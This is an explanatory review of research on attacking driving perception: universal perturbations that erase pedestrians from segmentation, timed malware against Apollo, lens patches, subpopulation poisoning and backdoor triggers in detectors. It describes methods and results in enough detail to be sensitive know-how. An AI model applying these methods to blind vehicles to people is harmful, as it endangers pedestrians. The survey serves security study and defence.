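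Low contrast is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is weak. Li and colleagues sorted their images into three levels of contrast and found the smallest average gaps at the highest level. However, the age gap showed little trend, at 18.3 points for the lowest level, 21.1 for the middle and 18.1 for the highest.

These factors occur together in photographs. A child may be small in the image, partly behind a parked car and in the shade at the same time, so a comparison by age attributes the effects of all three to age. Simulation can separate them, but it uses only a few artificial figures, and detectors may respond to those differently than to real people.

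### Can an attacker use a gap without touching the model?

Even a disturbance that treats everyone alike can hurt one group more. Suppose that a detector gives each pedestrian a score and reports those who score above zero. Within a group, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1. If a disturbance lowers every score by $s$, then

$$\text{miss rate} = \Phi(s-m)$$

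where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Take two invented groups, with miss rates of 5% and 25% when $s$ is zero. Lowering all scores by 0.5 raises the rates to about 13% and 43%. The second group suffers an 18-point rise and the first an 8-point rise, although nothing in the disturbance refers to either group. More people in the second group were already close to the threshold.

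This is poor targeting by the measures of Jagielski and colleagues, because collateral damage is nearly half of target damage. A stronger disturbance does not make the attack more selective. Lowering all scores by 3 raises the miss rates to about 91% and 99%, and the gap shrinks to 8 points because the detector misses almost everyone.

The same arithmetic may explain why two audits seem to disagree about bad conditions. Li and colleagues found a slightly wider age gap at night. Pathiraja and colleagues simulated fog and measured average recall, which is the share of people found, averaged over looser and stricter requirements for how closely the detector's boxes must match them. The largest gap between body sizes fell from 9.45 points in clear air to 3.24 in fog at 75% strength. That gap may have narrowed because the detector failed for everyone, which would not be an improvement in safety.

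To target one group, an attacker needs a change to the input that affects the model's output differently for different groups. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, looked for such changes outside driving, in a commercial-grade classifier that flags unsafe images such as pornography. They assume the attacker can only submit images and read the scores. An automated search tries many alterations and keeps those that push the scores for two groups of faces in opposite directions. The attacker then applies a successful alteration to any new face and infers the person's group from whether the classifier answers "unsafe" or "normal".

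Cerreta and Costa ran the search three times for each of three pairs of groups. The altered classifier distinguished black faces from white faces with 73% to 86% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was only 64% to 66% for gender and for age (25 and under versus over 25). They call the method a backdoor, although nobody plants anything in the model.

The title attributes the problem to social bias, but the method seems to need only a model that reacts differently to the two groups, for whatever reason. In another test, Cerreta and Costa made a handwritten-digit classifier that had never been trained on faces sort letters with 96% accuracy. Retraining to remove a demographic bias would therefore help in some cases and not in others, as they acknowledge. Mildly blurring, shifting or compressing the altered images lowered accuracy by at most 2.1 points. Limiting the number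 of queries looks more promising, since one search can take about 26 million, but they did not test it.

This result is far from a working attack on a car. Cerreta and Costa turned a model into a tool for recognising groups, whereas an attacker on the road would want a detector to overlook one group. The attacker would need a copy of the detector that can be queried millions of times to search for the right alteration, and would then have to apply that alteration to the camera images of a moving car, which probably requires access to the car's computer. Someone with that access could run a separate classifier to pick out the victims and would have little need for the detector's own bias.

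## Can one kind of road user be erased from what the car sees?

To make a car miss every pedestrian, an attacker needs a far larger blind spot than ordinary training leaves. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, created one in a semantic segmentation network. They computed a single faint noise pattern that hid most pedestrians, even in street photographs they had not used to make it, and left most other labels unchanged.

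Their pattern is a universal perturbation, meaning that the same pattern fools a model on most images. The attacker does the heavy computation once, then adds the pattern to every camera frame without needing to know what the frame shows.

### A goal with two parts

To make the pattern, Metzen and colleagues first ran the network on street images. Wherever it labelled a pixel "person", they substituted the label of the nearest pixel not labelled "person", so someone on a crossing might be relabelled as road. They then searched for one pattern that brought the network's output as close as possible to these edited versions, averaged over all the images. The search needs no human labels because it uses the network's own output.

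Let $P$ be the pixels that the network originally labelled "person", $B$ all the others, and $N$ the total number. Let $\ell_i$ measure how far the network's output at pixel $i$ is from the goal. The search tries to make this quantity small:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\left[\,\omega\sum_{i\in P}\ell_i + (1-\omega)\sum_{i\in B}\ell_i\,\right]$$

The first sum is about hiding pedestrians and the second about preserving the background. The weight $\omega$ sets how much each kind of pixel counts. If people fill 1% of an image and the weights are equal, the background contributes 99 pixels for every person pixel, so the search can do quite well by changing almost nothing. A larger $\omega$ corrects for this but preserves the background less well. Metzen and colleagues measured the trade-off on unseen images from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from 44 cities.

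| Weight on hiding | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 41% | 96% |
| Raised | 70% | 94% |
| Higher | 83% | 91% |
| Higher still | 88% | 89% |
| Highest tested | 92% | 86% |

In the terms used earlier, the last row is roughly 92 points of target damage and 14 points of collateral damage. (Only roughly, because Metzen and colleagues compared the network with its own earlier output and not with the truth.)

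If people fill 1% of an image of 1024 by 512 pixels, the pattern relabels about 4,800 person pixels and 73,000 background pixels (14% of the background), or 15 unintended changes for every intended one. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels look patchy, so anyone who inspected the output closely would probably become suspicious.

Hiding 92% of pedestrian pixels is also different from hiding 92% of pedestrians. The remaining 8% could be a few fully visible pedestrians or a small part of each one, and the rest of the car's software might treat those cases very differently.

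Some of these errors seem easier for an attacker to reduce than others. The pattern hid essentially all pedestrian pixels in the images used to make it, so it missed some in new images mostly because it fitted its own examples too closely. But it preserved only 87% of the background even in the images used to make it. When Metzen and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each image, they hid the pedestrians and preserved the background almost perfectly. The damage to the background therefore comes largely from using one pattern for every scene, at least with their method.

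Without adjustment, the same pattern also hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels in CamVid, another collection of driving images, while preserving 79.6% of the background. So an attacker would not need images from the exact streets where the car will drive, though the pattern becomes less selective on unfamiliar streets.

### Why one pattern can pick out a class

Metzen and colleagues had not assumed that such patterns exist. Their network produces 19 class scores for each of an image's 524,288 pixels, about 10 million numbers, from fewer than 1.6 million input values. Each input value also affects the labels of many neighbouring pixels, so an attacker cannot set the labels one at a time.

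The similarity between a network's decision boundaries around different images helps the attacker. In their survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) explain that a relatively small set of directions captures much of this similarity. The same change along one of those directions can push many different images across a boundary.

Selectivity requires something more, which the earlier linear model can illustrate if each class has its own weights. The score for "person" on an image $x$ is then $w_p\cdot x$. The attacker wants to lower that score without moving any of the others. A change leaves the other scores alone only if it is at right angles to all of their weights. If $\phi$ is the angle between $w_p$ and the space that the other weights span, a change of length $r$ can lower the person score by at most

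$$r\,\|w_p\|\sin\phi$$

Without the restriction, the maximum is $r\|w_p\|$. Selectivity doesn't reduce the effect at 90 degrees, but halves it at 30 degrees. A class that shares most of its features with others should therefore be harder to erase without affecting them. Deep networks are not linear, so this is only a guide to why selectivity can weaken an attack.

The same idea works in image classification, where a model gives the whole picture one label. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) made single patterns that fooled a classifier on a chosen group of classes and had limited influence on the rest. According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), they reasoned that a system that fails on everything arouses suspicion, while one that fails only on certain classes may not. A later version by the same group made the classifier give images of one chosen class a specific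 wrong label.

Computing the pattern only from images of the victim class is not enough to make it selective. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) computed patterns this way to harden models, and they still fooled the classifier on other classes very effectively. Selective erasure seems to depend on the second part of the objective, which penalises changes to everything else.

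### The follow-up on a real-time network

Metzen and colleagues attacked an early network design called FCN-8s. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues, 2021) studied the same question using ICNet, which can process roughly 20 full-size images a second. The team came from the Technical University of Braunschweig and Volkswagen.

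They used Metzen's method of editing the output to remove the pedestrians from one Cityscapes image and the cars from another. They report that this left the other classes completely intact. But these are only two examples, and each image had its own pattern, which makes the task easier.

For a universal pattern, Bär and colleagues used a different method, which needs no street images and tries to overexcite the network's internal layers. Pedestrians and cars vanished in all four of their examples, but the damage was indiscriminate, and the network's output no longer resembled a realistic street. The study therefore achieved selective erasure only for single images, whereas Metzen and colleagues had achieved it with a universal pattern.

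Bär and colleagues also tried cleaning the image before the network received it. One method replaced each small patch with the most similar patch from a library of clean images, and another averaged pixels that had similar surroundings. Used together, the two methods restored much of the correct labelling. However, the attacks in these tests were not designed to survive the cleaning, and Bär and colleagues point out that other researchers had already broken similar defences.

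### Damage moves between networks more easily than targeting

An attacker often has access only to a substitute for the network in the car. Metzen and colleagues tested whether an attack on one network also works on another, using a different pattern that makes the network report the same fixed street scene whatever the camera records. On FCN-8s, the output matched the chosen scene at 91% of pixels in unseen images. When they applied the pattern to PSPNet, which has a different design, the overlap between PSPNet's output and the correct labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the overlap with the chosen scene was only 9.5%.

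The 91% and the 9.5% are not directly comparable, because overlap is a stricter measure than the share of matching pixels, but the difference is too large for that to explain. The pattern still severely disrupted the second network's labeling, but it almost entirely failed to produce the labels the attacker wanted. A plausible reason is that each pixel has 18 possible wrong labels and the attacker wants a particular one. A change to the image that makes both networks mislabel a pixel need not make them choose the same wrong label.

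If the pedestrian-hiding pattern behaved the same way, it would scramble the whole scene on an unfamiliar network, and a car's other checks would be more likely to detect that. Metzen and colleagues do not report testing the pattern on such a network.

More recent studies complicate the first half of the finding, because damage does not always transfer between networks either. Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, fitted a separate patch, a small square of altered pixels, to each of seven networks. One was SegFormer, a transformer, which is a design many newer vision models use. SegFormer's own patch cut its score from 81.2 to 44.9 out of 100 on unseen images. But in all 42 pairings of a patch with a network it was not made for, the score was less than a quarter of a point lower than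 with a patch of random noise.

Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPatch*, made a patch that transfers to other networks by fitting it to two networks together, one of them a transformer. The patch lowered the scores of four further networks by between 10% and 17%. Two of those four are larger versions of a network used in the fitting. The other two have a different design, and their scores fell by a modest 10% and 13%.

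Neither study tried to erase a chosen class, so neither tests whether such targeting transfers from one network to another. The evidence on that question is still mainly Metzen's single experiment, which used one pattern and one pair of networks.

Small patches may nevertheless affect more of the image in current architectures. Shekhar and colleagues noticed that patches caused errors mostly near the patch in older convolutional networks, whereas in SegFormer the errors spread to distant parts of the image. An attacker would need errors to spread that way to erase every pedestrian with one small patch.

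Other recent work has different goals. *SegPAR* (Song, 2026) alters a single image class by class, using only the labels the network returns. The search is rewarded for every pixel whose label changes. *UniAda* (2026) computes universal patterns against end-to-end models. These models have no "person" output to suppress, so the attack targets steering and acceleration, and the error does not depend on who is in the road.

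### Malware that chooses its moment

Metzen and colleagues say their attack requires precise control of the digital image, which someone standing beside a road does not have. An attacker with access to the car's computer might have that control. Bär and colleagues mention another possible route, through images that cars may one day exchange to see around obstacles.

Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, worked out the first possibility. They assumed the attacker had the driving software's source code and could alter the live camera feed. Their malware estimates the positions of nearby objects from the camera images and selects the one closest to the car. A small neural network then predicts how much safety margin would remain if the attack began at that moment. The malware attacks only if that margin is small enough, making the object seem to move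 aside or disappear. It keeps each attack short enough to pass for one of the object detector's ordinary errors.

Jha and colleagues tested the method in simulation against Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, running with two cameras and a LiDAR. In the scenarios where the malware hid an object or made it seem to leave the car's path, they counted accidents in 299 of 568 runs (52.6%).

| Attack | Accidents, chosen moment | Accidents, random moment |
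|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian made to disappear | 82.6% | 10.4% |
| Pedestrian made to seem to move aside | 84.1% | 3.5% |
| Vehicle made to disappear | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Vehicle made to seem to move aside | 17.3% | 2.8% |

Jha and colleagues emphasise another comparison, in which fully random attacks caused no accidents in 131 runs. But those runs used a different traffic scenario, so the table is a fairer measure of the effect of timing. Overall, timing increased the number of accidents about tenfold.

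The attack targeted only the camera, and the LiDAR kept working. But Apollo's LiDAR detected pedestrians only at shorter range than vehicles. When the two sensors disagreed, the software delayed adding the person to its picture of the road, which removed most of the benefit of having a second sensor. The disappearing attack on pedestrians typically lasted 14 camera frames, a little under a second.

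Jha and colleagues defined "accident" loosely. The simulator stops when objects come within 4 metres, so they counted a run as an accident if the clear distance ahead ever fell below the car's comfortable stopping distance plus 4 metres. Some of these runs might have ended in hard braking without a collision. The team also partly simulated the malware by injecting errors into the running software, so the study is better evidence of how Apollo responds to a well-timed error than of how easily someone could install such malware.

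This only partly answers the objection about digital control. The malware shows that someone with access to the camera feed could do serious harm, but it alters one nearby object at a time and does not erase a whole class. An attacker with that much access may have little reason to want a universal pattern. Its main advantage would be that adding stored numbers to each frame takes far less computing than working out a new change 20 times a second.

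### Has anyone done it physically?

Most physical attacks on pedestrian detection hide a single person who carries or wears something. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test with a phone camera inside a vehicle. The detector found a person with more than 90% confidence when they held blank paper, but missed the same person when they held a printed patch. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, designed clothing that hides its wearer from detectors mounted above the road. Yan and Hu (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, present a more robust patch and say that earlier ones worked poorly under real-world variation.

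All of these attacks require the victim to carry the means of the attack, and other pedestrians remain visible. Someone who wanted to harm pedestrians in general could not use these attacks without the pedestrians' help.

A physical change that affects a whole class has to be somewhere that every image passes through, such as the lens. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) put a partly transparent patch over a camera lens, aiming to hide every stop sign without hiding seven other classes, including people. Their objective again had separate terms for hiding the target class and preserving the others. They considered it impossible to place pixel-by-pixel noise on a lens accurately enough, so their patch used a much coarser pattern.

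In a laboratory test with the camera pointed at a screen, the patch kept the detector from finding 42.27% of stop signs, while the detector still found nearly 80% of objects in the other classes. (Elsewhere the paper describes the 42.27% as a fall in average precision, a slightly different measure.) If the detector would otherwise have found nearly everything, the patch made it miss other objects at about half the rate it missed stop signs, which is far less selective than Metzen's digital pattern. The attacker also needs access to the lens, for example somewhere in the supply chain.

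So selectively erasing one class of object has been demonstrated physically for stop signs in the laboratory. None of the physical experiments described here did the same for pedestrians.

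## Can poisoned training data make a model fail one group?

An attacker who wants to hide a whole class of road user by evasion needs access to the car's computer or camera lens. A poisoning attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from, and has nothing left to do once the car is driving. Jagielski and colleagues showed in 2020 that poisoning can make a classifier fail on one natural group of inputs while it stays nearly as accurate on everything else. They mention street signs as a possible target, but their experiments used everyday photographs, faces, film reviews and census records.

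### How wrong labels produce a local error

In a subpopulation attack, the attacker uses a rule to pick out a group, then adds wrongly labelled examples of that group to the training set. For example, if a model sorts photographs of vehicles and animals, the attacker might add ordinary photographs of red lorries labelled "ship". Training adjusts the model to fit the labels as closely as possible, and a large model can fit both the false and the correct labels by changing its output only for images that resemble red lorries. It will then classify other red lorries as ships too, including ones the attacker has never seen.

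An attack on overall accuracy has to disturb the model's answers everywhere, so it needs far more poisoned data. Jagielski and colleagues put the usual amount at 10% or 20% of the training data. Making a network misclassify one particular image takes only about 50 false examples, but the attacker must know that exact image in advance, and the error does not extend to similar images. An attacker can't know exactly what a car's camera will record when a pedestrian steps out, so single-image attacks seem of little use here.

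The strength of a subpopulation attack depends on the ratio of false to real examples within the group. At a ratio of 1, half of the group's labels are wrong, even though the false examples can be a tiny share of the whole training set.

Jagielski and colleagues sometimes chose groups using human annotations, such as age. More often, they trained a model on separate data from the same source and sorted the examples into 100 clusters by similarity in its internal representation. In most tests, this model had the same architecture as the victim model.

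### How much damage a few examples did

The table gives results for the larger image and text models at a ratio of 1. Damage is in percentage points, and collateral damage is the mean for the attacks on the five worst-hit groups.

| Dataset and task | Accuracy before the attack | Target damage, worst-hit group | Target damage, mean of five worst | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, objects in photographs | 86.3% | 73.8 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
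| UTKFace, gender from faces | 96.3% | 50.0 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| IMDB, opinions in film reviews | 91.3% | 20.4 | 12.9 | 0.5 |

Jagielski and colleagues report that the 74-point rise on CIFAR-10 took 126 added examples in a training set of 25,000. The worst-hit group had an average size of 144 across three attack strengths. The 50-point rise on UTKFace took 29 examples in a set of 7,000. In both cases, the poison was about half a percent of the data or less.

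These are the worst results among 100 groups, and each comes from a small sample. If the groups were as common in the test data as in the training data, the CIFAR-10 figure comes from about 50 test images and the UTKFace figure from about 25. The average over the ten worst groups was lower, 51.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 32.9 on UTKFace, and there are no published figures for the other 90. An attacker targeting a particular group cannot assume it is vulnerable.

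The attack on faces also raised the error rate outside the target group by 2.9 points. The model originally made errors on 3.7% of faces, so this is an increase of nearly 80%. In a test set of about 6,000 faces, that is roughly 175 extra errors outside the group, compared with about 13 inside it. Some of the 175 may be ordinary variation between training runs. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop, but one who had trained only on the poisoned data would have no clean model to compare with.

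The attack lost most of its effect when the attacker's model had a different architecture from the victim's. Jagielski and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 groups using one network's features and attacked another network. The target damage fell to about 15–16% for most groups, with no more than 2% collateral damage. Quadrupling the number of false examples made almost no difference. This is probably because examples that are close together in one network's representation are more scattered in another's, so the victim model cannot easily treat them as one group.

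### Failing by age and ethnicity from pixels alone

Jagielski and colleagues also attacked groups that people would recognise. On UTKFace, they combined age bands with the dataset's racial categories and poisoned one combination at a time. The classifier had to tell men from women using only pixels, with no information about age or ethnicity. Its accuracy still fell from 100% to 60% on one combination and by 15.2 points on another.

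The 40-point drop is weak evidence on its own. It was identical at all three attack strengths, which suggests that the test set had very few people in that group. The average drop over the five worst-hit combinations, 19.2 points at a ratio of 2, is probably a better guide. The drop was larger, 33.5 points, for clusters chosen using the model's own features.

The result still matters because the classifier did not need to recognise age or ethnicity for its task. In this experiment, only its last layer was trained on faces. The other layers came from a network trained on general photographs, so the features that allowed the model to separate these groups existed before the face training. A pedestrian detector built on a similar general-purpose network might be able to separate people in the same way, even if its developer never labelled them by age.

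Other researchers have explicitly aimed to cause unequal treatment. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) designed poisoned examples to create or increase a disadvantage for a specific group. They tested the attack with knowledge of the model and its training data, and with access only to similar data. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes a method that makes a classifier less fair while maintaining its overall performance, and reports that the method outperformed earlier attacks on four types of model.

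### A proof that some models cannot be defended

Jagielski and colleagues proved that no automatic defence can protect one kind of learning algorithm. They assume that the data fall into $k$ non-overlapping groups and that there are only two possible labels. The algorithm gives each group whichever label is more common among that group's training examples.

Suppose a group has $m$ real examples, all with the correct label, and the attacker adds $\alpha m$ false ones. The share of wrong labels in the group is then

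$$\frac{\alpha m}{m+\alpha m} = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

This reaches one half when $\alpha$ is 1. The algorithm then has two equally large sets of contradictory labels and cannot tell which is genuine. With $n$ training examples in total, the smallest group has at most $n/k$ members. By the theorem, there is therefore always an attack that adds at most $n/k$ examples and makes the algorithm return its original answers with a probability below one half.

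When the groups are unequal in size, the attack can require far fewer false examples. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of 1,000 training examples in five groups, the smallest of which makes up 1% of the population. The general bound is 200 false examples, but more than 99% of the time the smallest group will have at most 20 members, so 20 false examples would normally be enough.

Some simple algorithms decide group by group, including those that copy the label of the most similar training examples. Earlier theoretical work suggests that neural networks behave similarly, but this is a conjecture, and the CIFAR-10 results fit it only loosely. In the worst-hit group, the error rose by 43 points at a ratio of 0.5, 74 at a ratio of 1 and 74 at a ratio of 2. A strict group-by-group learner would have been unaffected at 0.5, been right about half the time at 1 and failed completely at 2.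 The network began to fail while honest labels were still in the majority, and it never failed completely.

Jagielski and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem may not apply in practice. A model trained on real data may not decide group by group, and in their tests some groups were hard to attack and none fell to zero accuracy. The theorem also covers only defences that use no human input. Carefully labelled validation images could reveal the failure if someone knew which groups to check.

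The second reason seems especially important for driving. The theorem holds because the labels are the algorithm's only evidence, but a person looking at a street photograph can see that a pedestrian has no box around them.

### How four existing defences did

Jagielski and colleagues then tried defences designed for other kinds of poisoning. TRIM trains a model, discards the examples that fit it worst, and repeats. SEVER works similarly but discards examples that pull the model's parameters in unusual directions. To give both methods their best chance, the team gave them the exact number of false examples. The table shows the target damage in percentage points for four groups of faces, at a ratio of 2, when only the model's last layer was trained.

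| Group | No defence | With TRIM | With SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| B | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| C | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| D | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM completely repaired the damage to group A (the negative figure means the model did slightly better than before the attack) but made group D slightly worse. When false labels outnumber honest ones, the model may learn the false answer. The honest examples then fit badly, so TRIM discards them. Jagielski and colleagues demonstrated this on an artificial dataset with 20 honest examples and 30 false ones in the group. On film reviews, TRIM gave no protection to one model and reduced the damage to another by only about 8%.

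Activation clustering and spectral signatures are backdoor defences that look for unusual subsets of the training data in the network's internal representation. On faces, activation clustering found every false example, but it also discarded 25.7% of the training set. Losing so much good data hurt the model, and target damage fell only from 22.2% to 18.8%. Spectral signatures found 45% of the false examples, yet target damage rose to 29.0%.

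On film reviews, spectral signatures removed 15% of the training data and found 13.3% of the false examples, about as many as deleting reviews at random would have found. Activation clustering found 44.7% of the false examples and discarded 31.1% of the data, but the damage was almost unchanged. These false examples are ordinary members of the group, so there is little unusual about them to detect except their conflicting labels.

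### Why some groups resist

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) studied what makes a group hard to attack in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*. They used simple linear classifiers and a stronger attack that designs each false example. For thousands of groups, they measured how many false examples it took to make the model misclassify at least half of the group.

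Almost every group was easy to attack when the two classes overlapped heavily, but some groups were much harder to attack than others when the classes were well separated. Among the groups illustrated for one artificial dataset, attacking the hardest took false examples equal to almost 36% of the training set, while attacking the easiest took just over 5%.

A group was harder to attack when a model had to fit the clean data much worse in order to fail that group. The group's size and the model's original accuracy on it did not predict the difficulty well. If the fit has to worsen only slightly, the honest examples from other groups do little to counteract the poisoned ones. The linear calculation for erasing pedestrians led to a similar conclusion, that a class is hard to change alone when it shares its features with others.

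Rose and colleagues found no everyday description that reliably identified vulnerable groups. Two groups in the census data differed in a single attribute, but the attack needed more than three times as many false examples for one as for the other. More than a third of the census groups needed no attack, because the clean model already misclassified at least half of their members. These groups contained only people who earned $50,000 or less. The study covers only linear models, and a better attack could change how the groups rank by vulnerability.

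Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, tested whether larger models are easier to poison. They ran 1,626 experiments on census records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities, using groups defined by human annotations. They changed the labels of existing examples rather than adding false ones. At a ratio of 1, target damage was 82% higher in the largest models than in the smallest on census records and 27% higher on comments, but no higher on faces. At a ratio of 2, it was 89% higher on census records, 45% higher on comments and 22% higher on faces.

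The researchers argue that larger models are more vulnerable because they have enough capacity to memorise a group and treat it separately, whereas a small model has to give similar answers to neighbouring groups. This fits well with the results for one group of comments, where the attack caused 2% target damage in the smallest language model and 82% in a larger one. The evidence for images is weaker because it comes from only three sizes of one network design and eight groups of faces.

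The smallest groups were barely affected, with average target damage of 4% for comments and 9% for faces. Gupta and colleagues also found that damage tended to rise with group size. Rose and colleagues found that size matters little, but the two studies measured different things. Gupta and colleagues poisoned a fixed proportion of each group, so larger groups received more false labels. Rose and colleagues counted the false examples needed to reach a fixed level of failure.

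The striking figures from Jagielski and colleagues came mostly from clusters that a model already treated as similar. But groups with an everyday meaning, which an attacker is more likely to care about, have been harder to poison when only the image identifies them.

### From classifiers to pedestrian detectors

Searches of a large preprint archive in October 2026 found no study that poisoned a pedestrian detector to miss one natural subgroup of pedestrians, though one may exist elsewhere. Newer work on chosen groups includes *Spattack* (2025), which targets groups of recommender-system users. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) is a borderline case because it trained a detector to ignore anyone wearing a particular T-shirt, which is a trigger rather than a natural trait.

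The classifier results may not carry over to detectors. A classifier gives each image one label, while a detector must find every object, draw a box around it and name it. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, points out that a poisoned detector can therefore name an object wrongly, put it in the wrong place, report too many objects or report none. The TNO team expects that attacks on classifiers will not translate directly to detectors. In its test on images of military vehicles, a trigger-based attack worked only after the team had poisoned a substantial part of the training data.

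*STDLens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest experiment on people. It studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own private data and send only the resulting updates to a central server. The detector learned from everyday photographs held by 100 participants, 20 of whom falsified their labels for people. In the most damaging version, average precision for people fell from 52.4 to 18.1, while for cars it fell only from 74.1 to 72.8. So poisoning without a trigger can damage a detector selectively, though this attack targeted the entire class "person" rather than a particular group of people.

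The largest drop came when the malicious participants distorted the boxes around people. Average precision counts a badly placed box as an error, but a car might still brake for a pedestrian whose box is the wrong size. When the malicious participants left people unlabelled, which is closer to making them disappear, the score fell to 37.6, or to 45.0 with only 5 malicious participants. On a second dataset, which contains only people, 5 malicious participants who left people unlabelled lowered the score from 63.5 to 61.1.

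Chow and colleagues also built a defence that compares each participant's updates over time and expels those who keep pushing the model in the same direction. It restored the score for people to about 52 in all three versions of the attack. They did not test it against an attack on a subgroup, where the suspicious part of each update would probably be smaller.

The amount of poison needed is another obstacle to attacking driving datasets. A dataset might have 200,000 labelled pedestrians, with 3% of them, or 6,000, in the targeted group. This is about the share of children in the audit by Li and colleagues. At a ratio of 1, half of the group's labels must be wrong, so an attacker who can only change existing labels would have to corrupt 3,000 of them. One dishonest annotator who handles 5% of the images would see about 300 members of the group. Even if the annotator mislabelled them all,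 the ratio would be only about 0.05, a tenth of the lowest ratio that Jagielski and colleagues tested.

An outsider could instead add new examples, as Jagielski and colleagues assumed. That may work when a developer gathers images from the internet, but outsiders have little opportunity when a car maker records its own footage and directs its own labelling. A second annotator who looks at a false example can also easily recognise it as an error, so the attack relies on nobody checking. This is more likely with large public datasets, which Liezenga and colleagues assume developers cannot fully inspect by hand. They note that using these datasets, and models that others have already trained, is widely accepted in computer vision.

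Curating the data does not protect against tampering during training. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes an attack on an image classifier in which compromised training software can corrupt the labels of a chosen group as the model learns. This software has access to every example of the group, so the limit on the dishonest annotator does not apply, and inspecting the stored dataset would not reveal the tampering.

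The TNO team argues that testers would notice a detector that failed on a whole class without any trigger. A failure on a small subgroup is less obvious because it hardly changes the overall miss rate.

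## Can a hidden trigger choose the victim?

A backdoor's trigger lets an attacker switch a failure on or off, which the attacker cannot do after poisoning a model against a natural group. A trigger on one pedestrian or car could make a detector miss that road user while still finding the others in the image.

Research on backdoors began with image classifiers, as Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues recount in *BadDet+* (2026). Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described the idea in *BadNets* (2017), whose experiments included stop signs. An attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and changes their labels to one wrong class. The trained classifier then assigns that class to any image that contains the pattern.

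In *BadDet* (2022), Chan and colleagues applied the idea to object detectors and set out four goals. A trigger could make the detector report an object that is not there, mislabel the object that carries the trigger, mislabel every object in the image, or fail to detect objects. To choose a victim, the attack has to affect only the marked object, because mislabelling everything in view affects whoever is there.

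### How training plants the backdoor

Let $D_c$ be the clean training examples and $D_p$ the poisoned ones, which contain the trigger and carry the attacker's labels. If $L$ measures how far the output of the model $f_\theta$ is from a label, training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make this total small:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\sum_{(x',y')\in D_p} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y'\big)$$

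The model can satisfy both sums by treating the trigger as one more visual feature. It gives the correct answer when the trigger is absent and the answer the attacker chose when it is present.

A model learns an artificial trigger more easily than a subpopulation attack. No correctly labeled example contains the trigger, so nothing in the training data contradicts the false labels. In a subpopulation attack, the same group contains correct and false labels that conflict.

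An ordinary test measures only the errors a network makes when no trigger is present. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, planted a backdoor in a semantic segmentation network so that it labelled 94% of car pixels as road when the trigger was present. On clean images the network scored 63.1 out of 100, against 63.2 for one without a backdoor. A larger clean test set would measure that score more precisely but would still contain no triggers. To find the backdoor, the tester would have to guess the trigger or use a tool that searches the model for unknown ones.

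### Has the object really disappeared?

A detector can report one object several times, which complicates the attacker's task. Dunnett and colleagues found that earlier studies had counted a mislabelling attack as a success whenever the detector reported the wrong class, even if it also reported the right one. They repeated the original BadDet attack on three detectors with COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The detectors reported the attacker's class for over 99% of marked objects but still reported the true class for 45% to 76% of them.

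The discrepancy was even larger on photographs of real traffic signs with physical triggers. One detector reported the attacker's class for 94% of the marked signs, but it also reported the true class for 99% of them. Software that receives two labels for one sign may act on either, so the 94% success rate is little help in predicting what the car would do.

Dunnett and colleagues added a training penalty to stop detectors from reporting the true class of an object with a trigger. The penalty grows when the model is confident in that class. In the COCO tests, the detectors then reported the true class for only 1.5% to 3.2% of objects with triggers.

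The same method can make detectors miss objects. Across four detectors, it hid 93% to 98% of traffic signs to which the team had digitally added the trigger. On clean images, the detectors' average precision was 1 to 6 points lower than normal, and a 6-point drop might well alert a developer.

### Adding a condition to the trigger

Zhang and colleagues tried to make the backdoor more selective with what they call an instance-level attack, in which the network should erase only the car that carries the trigger. The network relabelled 91% of the marked car's pixels as road. It scored 64.2 on the rest of the image, close to its 64.6 on clean images. The other cars count towards the 64.2, so this is fairly good evidence that the damage stayed on the marked car.

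The conditional attack requires the trigger to be on a car of a particular colour. The network should label a car normally if it has only the trigger or only the colour. When both conditions held, the network labelled 90% to 92% of car pixels as road, or 95% to 99% as another kind of object, depending on the attack's goal.

These figures show that the attack works when a car has both the right colour and the trigger, but not that it needs both. The clean images cover cars of the right colour without the trigger, but Zhang and colleagues give no failure rate for cars of other colours with the trigger. Their accuracy score for triggered images appears to leave out all car pixels, so it would not reveal those failures either. A network that erased every car with the trigger, whatever its colour, could therefore produce much the same results.

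The test lacks the most important comparison group for distinguishing the target from collateral damage. If the condition were a pedestrian's trait, that group would be people without the trait who happened to carry the trigger. The same problem would arise if the condition were a place.

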